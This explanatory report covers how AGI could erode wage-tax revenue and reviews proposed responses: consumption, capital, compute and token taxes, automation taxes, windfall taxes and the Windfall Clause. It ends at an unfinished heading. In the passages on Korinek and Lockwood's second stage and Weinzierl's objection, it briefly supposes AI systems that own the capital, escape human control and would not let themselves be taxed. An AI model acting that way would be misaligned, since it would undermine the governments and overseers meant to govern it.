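# Fiscal policy for AGI: shrinking wage taxes, new taxes on AI and universal basic income

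## How AGI could weaken taxes on wages

Governments in rich countries get most of their money by taxing people's work, through income tax and the payroll taxes that help fund public pensions and health care. Much of the rest comes from taxes on spending. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some economists call transformative AI, is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. If AGI took over most jobs, wages could shrink to a small part of the economy. Revenue from wage taxes would shrink too, just as more people needed help from the state. Proposed remedies include taxes on computing power, capital and windfall profits, and a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person. The case for any of them depends on how much revenue governments would lose.

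A tax base is the income, spending or property on which a government charges a tax. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land. An investment's normal return is the smallest profit that makes it worthwhile, given its risk. Economic rent is income beyond what was needed to bring about the investment or activity, such as monopoly profit.

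### How much US revenue rests on work

Taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), from the research institute RAND. Another RAND paper, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), traces 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 to individual income taxes and payroll taxes. It loosely describes all of this as coming from labor income, but individual income tax also covers dividends, interest and capital gains. Two-thirds is therefore the better measure of the revenue that a fall in wages would put at risk.

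Well-paid people pay much of that two-thirds, because income tax rates rise with income. Price, Martineau and Wenger cite an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. Losing those jobs would cost the Treasury more than losing the same number of jobs with average pay.

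Income that moves from workers to owners is still taxed, but more lightly under US law. The top federal rate on labor income is 37 percent. The corporate rate is 21 percent and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). A good deal of capital is also held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that the law shelters from tax.

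### A ceiling on what wage taxes can raise

If labor's share of income falls, a government can tax the remaining wages at higher rates to make up for it, but only up to a limit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out that limit in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

In the model, the economy produces output Y from capital K and labor L according to Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), a standard textbook form in which A is productivity and α is capital's share of output. Competing employers pay workers what their work adds to output, so wages total (1 − α)Y. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises τ(1 − α)Y.

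A higher rate also makes people work less. The symbol ε measures how strongly: if ε is 0.5, a 1 percent cut in the share of pay that workers keep reduces the labor they supply by about half a percent. Less labor means less output, though only in proportion to labor's role in production. Putting the two effects together, revenue varies with τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)). That expression peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and at the peak:

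**maximum labor-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

With ε at 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Labor share (1 − α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Ceiling on revenue, as a share of output | Growth in output needed to keep the maximum amount unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (α = 1/3) | 75% | 50% | starting point |
| 45% | 82% | 37% | 1.36-fold |
| 10% (α = 0.9) | 95% | 9.5% | 5.25-fold |
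| 1% | 99.5% | 1% | about 50-fold |

The rates in the second column are upper limits that no sensible government would charge, and the US is far below them now. US governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP, according to the figure Korinek and Lockwood use. By their formula, once the labor share falls below about 29 percent, no wage tax could raise 25 percent of output, so wage taxes alone could not fund a government of today's size relative to the economy.

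Economists disagree about the right value of ε, but it hardly affects the ceiling on wage tax revenue if AGI makes the labor share very small. With a labor share of 10 percent, the ceiling is 10 percent of output if people ignore taxes entirely and 9.1 percent if ε is 1. The ceiling is low in both cases because the labor share is small.

### A falling share and a falling amount

If the labor share drops from two-thirds to a tenth, the ceiling on wage-tax revenue falls by four-fifths as a share of output. The government could still raise as many dollars as before, adjusted for inflation, if output had meanwhile grown 5.25-fold (last column of the table). Output here is measured at the revenue-maximizing tax rate, after people have cut their hours. Korinek and Lockwood say that total labor earnings could rise or fall, since AI that could depress the labor share this much should also raise output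 dramatically.

Labor's share of GDP could fall with little effect on workers' total income. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the US economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. They stress that their three scenarios are not predictions. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned anyway (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) singles out this result as the central point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, arguing that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income.

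He is right about total wages, but tax revenue also depends on who earns them. In the same scenario, pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) ends 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, pay in all other occupations ends 34 percent higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Under a progressive income tax, shifting a fixed sum of wages from managers and lawyers to electricians and builders would probably reduce revenue.

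Whether wage taxes recover after 2030 depends on whether people keep some work that machines cannot do. Korinek and colleagues note that in standard models, workers eventually receive all the gains from higher productivity. Firms can always build more machines, so competition pushes the return on capital back to its usual level and leaves the rest to workers. This is the best theoretical reason to expect wage taxes to recover, but it holds only if labor stays scarce and necessary. The model behind the extreme scenario guarantees this by leaving out robotics and letting AI affect only cognitive tasks, a guarantee that full AGI removes. Korinek and Lockwood consider the limit in which labor drops out of production, although they allow that customers may still want some things made by people. Economists have not settled how close a real economy would come to that limit. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin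 Jones and Charles Jones found that capital's share of income could level off well below 100 percent even under nearly complete automation.

### What the 2026 budget projections found

Iselin and Nunn (2026), economists at Yale's Budget Lab, project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue in 2030. That is 3.3 percent more than the Congressional Budget Office's baseline forecast. The gain would be roughly twice as large if capital and labor kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift toward capital costs the Treasury around $200 billion a year by 2030. Because tax rates are progressive, taxes on wages would also raise more if AI widened pay gaps and less if it narrowed them.

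*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) builds four scenarios on the CBO's 30-year projections. It leaves tax and spending laws unchanged and doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, against the baseline |
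|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to present income | 39% of GDP lower |
| 2 | 0.5 points | none | the top fifth, from both capital and labor | 49% of GDP lower |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | the top fifth, from both capital and labor | 49% of GDP lower |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but ends with the same debt, because capital income is taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues estimated an effective tax rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn only the normal return. For existing assets and profits above the normal return, they combined corporate tax with a reduced capital gains rate to get 28 percent. They assumed that AI income would split evenly between the two kinds, which gives 19 percent, and then subtracted four points for evasion.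 The resulting 15 percent compares with an average federal rate of 25.9 percent on households in the top fifth. In the baseline, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent. The fourth scenario ends 49 percentage points below that, at roughly 126 percent. If those same households received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would end 94 points below the baseline, at roughly 81 percent.

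The 15 percent figure is rough because it relies on a guess that profits split evenly between normal returns and everything else. If AI profits were mostly monopoly rent, they would face a rate nearer 28 percent, slightly above the average rate for the top fifth, and much of the supposed loss would disappear.

The debt figures also make the tax system look better than it is, because most of the improvement comes from spending. Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from government programs growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. For instance, once Americans have retired, their Social Security pensions rise with prices and not with wages, so in a fast-growing economy retirees fall behind workers, which Congress may not allow. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement "may prove at least partly illusory" because federal revenue and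 most spending outside the big benefit programs have shown no trend relative to GDP in six decades.

In both studies, AI improves the federal budget under current law, but by less than the economic growth would suggest. Neither study supports the idea that revenue is about to collapse.

### Would the labor share have to fall to 21 percent?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, goes further and argues that governments should not change the tax base. In a May article, ITIF (2026) calculated how far the labor share would have to fall for tax revenue to drop below its starting level. It assumed that GDP would grow at its 2004 to 2024 average rate, that labor income would be taxed at 17 percent, and that the labor share would start at 57 percent and revenue at $4.7 trillion. The labor share would have to fall to about 52 percent within one year, 47 percent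 within two or 21 percent within ten. From the 1950s to 2023, it mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the test is easy to pass. Revenue in the calculation grows from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in one year, or about 4 percent, which only makes sense if inflation is included. With growth of 2 percent, closer to the real growth rate of the US economy, the same method gives a year-ten threshold of about 39 percent. The test also requires only that revenue stay at its starting level. At ITIF's threshold, the government in year ten would collect the same number of dollars from an economy about 55 percent larger, so revenue would have fallen from 17 percent of GDP to about 11 percent.

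If machines can do nearly all work, the labor share could plausibly fall to 21 percent, but growth could also be much faster than the average of the past 20 years. ITIF combined a collapsing labor share with ordinary growth. Its method holds taxes on everything other than labor at about 7 percent of GDP. On that assumption, if output grew 2.3-fold in ten years, or about 9 percent a year, revenue would stay above its starting level even with no wages. The method also underestimates revenue because it adds no extra tax from the growing income of capital. ITIF's conclusion about revenue in dollars could therefore hold under AGI, though revenue would still fall by more than half as a share of the economy.

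Its other argument is that workers displaced by industrial machinery, and later by computers, found new occupations, some of which the new technology had created. This is decent evidence about AI that does only some jobs, but it has little bearing on AI that could also do the new ones.

### When AI replaces nearly everyone

None of these budget projections describes anything close to AGI. The harshest scenario from Dynan and colleagues removes 6 percent of workers. If labor income starts at 60 percent of national income and stays flat while GDP rises by 35 percent over 30 years, labor's share is still about 44 percent at the end. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches almost the same share by 2030, with people still doing more than half of cognitive work and all the physical work they do now. The budget gain that Iselin and Nunn found is also for 2030. Korinek and Lockwood follow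 the economy to the end of human labor, but only in theory, without a budget forecast.

In a RAND study, Price and Suresh simulated the federal budget for a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and for a hypothetical economy in which it displaces all workers. They modeled four cases, varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or sell it at cost. Overall, they judge federal revenue to be "highly vulnerable to labor-displacing AI."

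The cases with new jobs are milder, but even if workers found jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would match a recession. The two cases without new jobs are more relevant to AGI, because a machine that can do nearly all work can also do most of the new jobs. Households live mainly on wages, so when wages stop, they spend less, and businesses lose customers and pay less tax.

How much is left to tax then depends on how firms price AI. If a few companies own the systems and charge monopoly prices, most of the wages that AI replaces become profit. The government could still tax this profit, which is a form of economic rent, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If anyone can use highly capable AI for about what it costs to run, competition lowers prices until little profit remains. Price and Suresh point out that GDP in dollars, and federal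 revenue with it, could then shrink even if the economy produced as much as before. Lower prices would make the government's purchases cheaper but would not reduce the federal debt, which is fixed in dollars and already exceeds a year's GDP. People would in this case benefit from AI through cheaper goods and services, and neither a wage tax nor a profit tax would capture that benefit.

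## Taxing consumption, capital, computing power or AI tokens instead

People whose income no longer comes from wages still spend money, and governments can tax that spending. Korinek and Lockwood propose a two-stage plan based on this. While people do most of the consuming, governments would shift from taxing wages to taxing consumption. If AI systems later own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce, human spending will be too small a share of the economy to fund a government, which would then have to tax capital.

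Korinek is connected to an AI company as first author of the scenarios for the Anthropic Institute. A tax on consumption would probably suit an AI developer better than a tax on its computers. But the case for taxing consumption is much older than the AI industry, and rests on theorems that Peter Diamond, James Mirrlees, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in the 1970s.

### Why tax spending and leave saving alone

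Suppose someone can spend $1,000 today or invest it for 30 years at 5 percent. With no tax, the investment grows to about $4,320. A 30 percent tax on each year's return lowers the return to 3.5 percent and the final sum to about $2,810, which is 35 percent less. Anyone who spends the $1,000 at once avoids that tax, so it discourages saving and therefore the investment that makes the economy grow. A 25 percent consumption tax reduces what the money buys by a fifth whether the owner spends it now or in 30 years, so the reward for waiting stays the same.

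In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes the normal return to capital can always switch to a higher consumption tax that raises as much money and leaves nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning power never change. Neither assumption would hold for workers whom AI was replacing at different speeds, so the result is useful as a guide but isn't guaranteed to hold.

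A permanent consumption tax also taxes wealth that people already own. In the model, a consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages plus a one-time tax of t/(1 + t) on existing savings. If wages disappear, only the tax on savings is left. A consumption tax can therefore still redistribute in an economy without work, because the rich pay it as they spend and the government can return the money in equal payments to everyone.

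Consumption is about two-thirds of income, so a consumption tax that replaced every other US tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent (0.25 ÷ ⅔) to raise the 25 percent of GDP that US governments now collect. The highest standard rate of value-added tax (VAT) in the European Union is Hungary's, at 27 percent. Any exemptions or evasion would push the necessary rate above 37.5 percent. If the owners of AI reinvested so much that consumption fell to a third of income, the rate would have to be 75 percent. By the formula above, introducing even the 37.5 percent tax without warning would take about 27 percent of the buying power of existing savings, including those of retirees who had already paid income tax on the money.

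At some point, raising the consumption tax mostly leads people to trade off the books or make at home what they would otherwise buy. Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on the normal return to capital can play a supporting role once the consumption tax reaches that limit. The economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a low tax on capital does little harm while still taking the most from those who own the most.

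### When to tax capital directly

A consumption tax takes little from someone who owns a fortune and rarely spends it, and the fortune keeps growing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would end the scarcity of labor that now pushes wages up as capital grows, so people who began with more wealth or saved more of it would get further and further ahead of everyone else. They want steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid them by moving their capital abroad.

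They disagree with Korinek and Lockwood partly about what inequality is. Korinek and Lockwood judge a tax by what people get to consume. If a large fortune also buys political power, leaving it untaxed until someone spends it is dangerous, and slower growth may be an acceptable result of taxing it sooner. Getting countries to coordinate is the harder problem. The closest precedent is the 15 percent global minimum tax on large multinational companies, but in January 2026 the participating countries exempted US-based groups from its main provisions.

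Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing capital itself in their second stage, where an AI system owns all the capital. The system uses some output for its own purposes, the government takes a fraction τ of the rest, and people live on what the government collects. The remainder becomes next year's capital, so a higher τ gives people more now but leaves less to tax later.

Let β be how much people value consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year, and let their well-being rise with the logarithm of what they consume. The part of their lifetime well-being that depends on the tax rate is then

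**ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²**

The first term rises with τ because people receive a larger share every year, while the second falls because capital grows more slowly. Their sum is largest when τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4 percent.

A 4 percent tax is heavier than it sounds because it falls every year on the capital as well as on its return. If capital yields 20 percent after the AI system's own spending, the tax takes about a quarter of the yield (0.04 × 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 24 percent). Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who care more about keeping their consumption even over time. With growth that fast, these people expect to be much richer later and want more of the money now, so the best rate rises to about 11 percent, or nearly two-thirds of the yield.

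The economist Matthew Weinzierl sees these changes as less of a break with current policy than Korinek and Lockwood do. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow, but expects the rates to be fairly low if AI makes society very rich. He also points out that governments already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, regardless of what the theory recommends. In his view, these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that benefit could far outweigh the lost investment.

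His other objection, that AI systems in charge would have no obvious reason to let people tax them, is more damaging. Korinek and Lockwood's formula assumes that a government can still collect taxes. That is reasonable for one of the cases they consider, in which a few human owners are so rich that they reinvest almost everything. But the 4 percent rate has little meaning for AI that no human controls.

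### What the IMF recommends

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises governments on tax, has looked mainly at the nearer future. Its staff paper *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, June 2024) advises against a special tax on AI. Tax officials would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, companies would relabel their assets to pay less tax, and AI systems are easy to move abroad.

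They recommend higher taxes on capital income in general and a supplementary tax on excess profits in any industry. In advanced economies, average tax rates on capital and labor were similar in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. Such a gap encourages people who run their own businesses to take their pay as capital income. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this practical reason to tax capital.

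Brollo and colleagues also want governments to reconsider tax breaks that favor automation. Most countries tax investment in software and computers more heavily than investment in buildings, but a few, including the United States, Germany and Singapore, tax it less heavily. Since 2018, US tax law has let companies deduct much or all of the cost of software and computers in the year they buy them, while they must spread the deduction for an office building over 39 years. The full deduction was due to expire, but in 2025 Congress made it permanent.

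The IMF's position on AI taxes has not changed since then. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues 2026), a staff note from April 2026, warns against "blunt 'robot taxes'". *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm 2026), by two IMF economists, calls AI-specific taxes ill-suited to the purpose. Both papers give their authors' views, not official policy, but the IMF's managing director expressed a similar view in October, writing in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva 2026) that tax systems should neither excessively favor nor impede automation. In November, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann 2026) reported that the IMF was still not proposing an AI tax.

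IMF economists have changed how they would tax capital. Barhoumi and colleagues doubt that higher corporate taxes could replace much of the lost wage tax, because companies can move and countries compete for them. They would rather tax individuals' capital income and capture more economic rent. The IMF's October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* goes further in avoiding taxes on investment. According to Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, it estimates that letting companies deduct investment costs immediately, while still taxing the rents from those investments, would raise the long-run capital stock of advanced economies by 6.4 percent. This is consistent with the 2024 advice if the deduction covers every kind of investment, because the tax system would then treat office buildings the same as software and stop favoring automation.

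### Computing power and tokens

A tax on computing power seems to avoid the problem of deciding which software replaces workers, since tax officials only have to count chips or measure their use. Korinek and Lockwood classify it as a tax on capital. Like a tax on robots, it makes owning the machines less profitable, so companies build fewer of them. Both taxes are therefore poor ways to raise money while people still do most of the consuming, unless consumption taxes have reached their limit. They make more sense if AI systems come to own the capital, because those systems would then rely mainly on computers to produce things.

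A token tax is harder to classify because what it taxes depends on the customer. It is a consumption tax when someone pays a chatbot to plan a holiday, but it raises production costs when a company uses tokens to write software. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use.

The exemption keeps companies that build on each other's work from paying tax on earlier tax. Suppose a developer sells access to its model, a second company uses it to build a coding agent, and a third uses the agent to make an app for the public. If a 10 percent tax applies to every sale, each company passes on the tax it has paid, and the next company pays tax on that tax. Under a 10 percent VAT, each company reclaims the tax on its purchases and in effect pays only on the value it has added.

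| Seller | Price before its own tax, if every sale is taxed | Tax on every sale | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $100.00 | $10.00 | $10 |
| Maker of the coding agent | $210.00 | $21.00 | $10 |
| Maker of the app | $331.00 | $33.10 | $10 |
| Total tax | | $64.10 | $30 |

The app costs the public $364.10 under the tax on every sale and $330 under VAT. One company that did all three jobs itself would owe only $30 under either tax, so taxing every sale favors large companies that build their own models. The IMF finds a similar effect in existing VAT systems that do not fully refund the tax on business purchases. Lawder reports that costs then cascade through supply chains.

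A VAT that exempts business use of AI still taxes that use once, when the public buys an app whose price includes the cost of the tokens that went into it. But a separate token tax that exempts businesses would cover only what people buy for themselves, such as chatbot subscriptions, which is a narrow base from which to replace wage taxes.

Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, sponsored a token-tax bill in the US House of Representatives in September 2026. One difficulty with such a tax is that tokens are not a standard unit. Each developer decides how its models divide text, so a company could cut its tax bill by switching to longer tokens. Falling prices are another problem. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the cost of using certain leading models has dropped by more than 99 percent. If the price of a million tokens fell from $10 to 10 cents, a tax of $1 per million tokens would rise from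 10 percent of the price to ten times the price. And if only one country has the tax, customers can buy from a developer in another.

Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez answer the worry about enforcement in *Token Taxes* (2026). They would collect the tax where customers use AI, so companies could not avoid it by moving data centers abroad. They propose checking companies' token counts through audits in stages, beginning with tests from outside and ending with inspections of the systems themselves. This could work for a handful of large developers, but it would be much harder for models with public weights, which people can run on their own computers without buying tokens.

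Taxing a percentage of what customers pay, instead of a fixed sum per token, would solve two of the problems more simply. AI companies could not reduce the tax by using longer tokens, and the tax could not grow to many times the price. But if businesses could claim a refund, this would be an ordinary VAT on AI services. Countries that already have a VAT would gain little from a separate token tax, and the United States, which has none, could raise far more by taxing all consumption.

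### Taxes to slow automation

A tax meant to raise money should change people's behavior as little as possible. Some economists favor taxing AI in order to change behavior, so that companies replace workers more slowly. The better such a tax works, the less automation there is to tax, so it cannot also be a dependable replacement for wage taxes.

The usual argument for taxing automation is that a company that replaces a worker saves the wage, while the public pays the unemployment benefit and the worker may spend months looking for another job. Brollo and colleagues simulated a temporary automation tax that funded unemployment benefits, and compared it with raising the same money from a tax on wages. The automation tax held unemployment down but also reduced average wages, because companies became less productive. People were worse off overall if changing jobs was fairly easy. They were better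 off if it was very hard, even when the government placed no value on redistribution.

Other research that Brollo and colleagues review also supports only a limited tax. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a case for taxing automation during a transition but not in the long run. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax on robots is between 1 and 3.7 percent of their price, which would slow few companies down. Uwe Thuemmel found that a subsidy can be better than a tax, depending on whose jobs the robots take. In several of these models, an automation tax is useful only because the government cannot adjust its general taxes on labor and capital as it would like.

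*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models an economy in which workers are also customers. If ten equal companies sell to the same workers, a company that lays someone off keeps all of the saved wage but bears only about a tenth of the lost sales. Each company therefore automates more than is good for the companies as a group, even when all of them can see what is happening. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task fixes this, but a tax on capital income or a universal basic income does not, because neither of those changes whether one more layoff is profitable.

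The trap depends on companies not getting the wages they save back as sales. If owners spend their higher profits on the same companies' products, or the government taxes the profits and hands out the money, much of the lost demand comes back. The right tax would therefore depend on how fast companies automate and how much of the profits and benefits people spend. Governments would have to estimate both while the economy was changing quickly.

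These taxes would be most useful before AGI arrives. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing robots or computing power can push inventors toward technology that makes workers more productive, but they find that this stops working once labor has lost most of its value. A tax could then keep people in jobs only by preventing companies from using machines that do the same work for less, which would reduce the output the government could tax and share.

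## Windfall taxes, the Windfall Clause and public shareholdings

AI will bring its owners some money without any extra work or investment. A government could tax only those gains and share them without slowing AI down. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why machines that replace workers produce such gains, and why workers may get none of them unless governments intervene.

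### Who gains when machines replace workers

When a new technology lets an economy produce more, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be ahead. The market doesn't make them do this, and Korinek and Stiglitz think it rational for workers to oppose a technology that leaves them poorer. Compensation can also fail if collecting and paying out the money costs the economy too much.

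The production formula from the discussion of wage taxes shows where the money could come from. If capital and labor each earn half of an output of 100, workers and owners receive 50 each. Adding machines that do the work of 44 people for every 100 already employed raises output to 120. Competition from the machines cuts workers' pay from 50 to about 42, and whoever built the machines receives about 18. The owners of the old capital now receive 60, because every building and vehicle has more labor working with it. They did nothing to earn the extra 10. If the government took a little over 8 of it and gave it to the workers, nobody would be worse off.

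Taxing that gain would not discourage anyone from building the old capital, because it already exists. Land is similar, because its supply is fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that the tax has this advantage only if officials can tell old capital from new, since taxing new machines would discourage people from building them.

They also answer the objection that compensation interferes with the free market. If people could have insured themselves against AI before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would now be paying the losers under contract. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about something not yet invented.

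An inventor's own profit is harder to tax safely, because the hope of profit is often the reason for inventing. But where few people have the necessary skills, or the first company into a market can keep rivals out, the profit exceeds what the invention cost. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have done much differently if the government had announced in advance that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is plausible for a founder, but less convincing for investors who put tens of billions into data centers and need a few huge successes to pay for the failures.

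### Telling a rent from a reward for risk

Korinek and Lockwood write that governments could in principle tax economic rents at close to 100 percent without discouraging investment, because a rent is by definition a return beyond what the investor needed to invest. But once a lucky investment has paid off, its return looks much the same as a rent.

Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion trying to build AGI. Nine lose everything and the tenth takes in $110 billion. Together they have made only $10 billion on $100 billion of spending, even though the winner's $100 billion profit looks like a windfall. If the government took half of that profit, the group would get back only $60 billion of the $100 billion it spent, so investors who expected the tax would not have funded any of the companies.

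A cash-flow tax avoids this in theory. Companies deduct all their investment immediately, but not loan interest, and the government refunds losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. At a rate of 50 percent, the government would pay each failed company $5 billion and collect $50 billion from the winner, for a net gain of $5 billion. Investors would in effect put up half the money and receive half the proceeds, so they would still earn 10 percent. At a rate near 100 percent, taxpayers would bear nearly all the losses, and it's hard to imagine voters agreeing to send billions to failed AI companies.

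Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a windfall profits tax that starts when returns pass a set threshold. European Union governments agreed to a similar tax in 2022, charging oil and gas companies at least 33 percent on profits above 120 percent of their recent average. A young AI company that has mostly made losses has no useful average, so the threshold would have to be a rate of return on the money invested, which raises the problem of risk again.

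A surprise tax on existing fortunes would come too late to discourage the investment that created them. Korinek and Lockwood still consider it impractical, because governments cannot credibly promise to impose it only once. Investors can plan better around terms they know in advance, and a company can offer such terms itself.

### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies would sign before any of them came close to earning that much. The contract would be with a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and spends it for the public good.

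The payment depends on a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world GDP. In the report's illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world GDP, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world GDP, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of profits above that. As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a company never ends up with less money because it earned more.

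In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world GDP, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above the first threshold. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has since passed it. The news agency Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its net income as $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, an annual rate of about $261 billion. That is 0.21 percent of world GDP, if world GDP is about $125 trillion. The first $125 billion is exempt, so Nvidia would owe 1 percent of the remaining $136 billion, or about $1.4 billion. However, the clause counts profit before tax, and net income is profit after tax. If tax takes about a sixth of Nvidia's profit, the payment would be $1.9 billion.

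| Yearly profit, as a share of world GDP | Profit in dollars | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (Nvidia's net income) | $261 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.5 trillion | $261 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $12.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 18% |

Under the Windfall Clause, a company earning 2 percent of world GDP would have to give away as much as Nvidia now earns. Split equally among everyone in the world, that would be a little over $30 per person per year. The clause would raise far less if several companies shared the profits. One company earning 9 percent of world GDP would owe about $2 trillion, but ten companies earning 0.9 percent each would owe only $100 billion in total.

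### Why company law might allow it

Directors have a duty to act in their shareholders' interests, which seems to rule out promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues looked mainly at the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Delaware courts let directors make reasonable donations that could benefit the company, for instance by winning goodwill. The courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a rough guide to what is reasonable.

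A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. Their example is a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at about 10 percent a year and weighted by that 1 percent chance, the promise costs about $650 million, compared with the $447 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues liken the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion.

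This legal argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer. By the same method, if there were a 10 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $170 billion. Directors would struggle to justify spending that much on goodwill.

### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money. They want distributors to spend it where it does the most good, answer to the public and give people around the world some say. They lean toward spreading it globally but don't settle whether each country or each person should get an equal share.

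The Windfall Clause differs from a tax mainly in its global reach, since a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. If an American company earns the windfall, a US tax on its profits would do little for workers in India who lose their jobs to its products. The clause is also voluntary, and signing it would not protect a company from taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace it, and they accept that taxes set by elected governments are often more legitimate.

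### Would companies sign, and would they pay?

One objection to the Windfall Clause is that companies have no reason to sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that signing would help companies recruit researchers, please customers and make governments less likely to seize their profits. But they also note that the companies most willing to sign should be those least likely to earn a windfall. And an investor choosing between two otherwise equal AI companies would prefer the one that had not signed. To address this, their report proposes paying distributors in shares that rank behind those of new investors, though this would be more complicated to arrange.

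A company that had signed the Windfall Clause might try to move its profits out of reach. The contract could cover the whole corporate group, including foreign subsidiaries, so shifting profits between them would achieve nothing. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would not help much, because the sale price would count as profit. Spending is a bigger loophole, because a company could keep its reported profit low for years by putting its income into research and expansion. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed clause would encourage unnecessary spending.

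Enforcement is the most serious weakness. A company earning several percent of world GDP could outspend anyone who sued it, and might be able to pressure judges and lawmakers. The report suggests choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures work only if the company obeys the court. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that keeping such companies under the law was an unsolved problem. Taxes face the same danger, but a tax authority has police and prosecutors behind it.

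Critics can also object that the clause leaves too much power in private hands. It shares profits but not control of the AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of control. They would even give companies some influence over how distributors spend the money, to make signing more attractive. That influence could make winning the race to AGI more tempting, because a chief executive who cannot freely spend the shareholders' profits might get to direct a charitable fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

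### A model of the race

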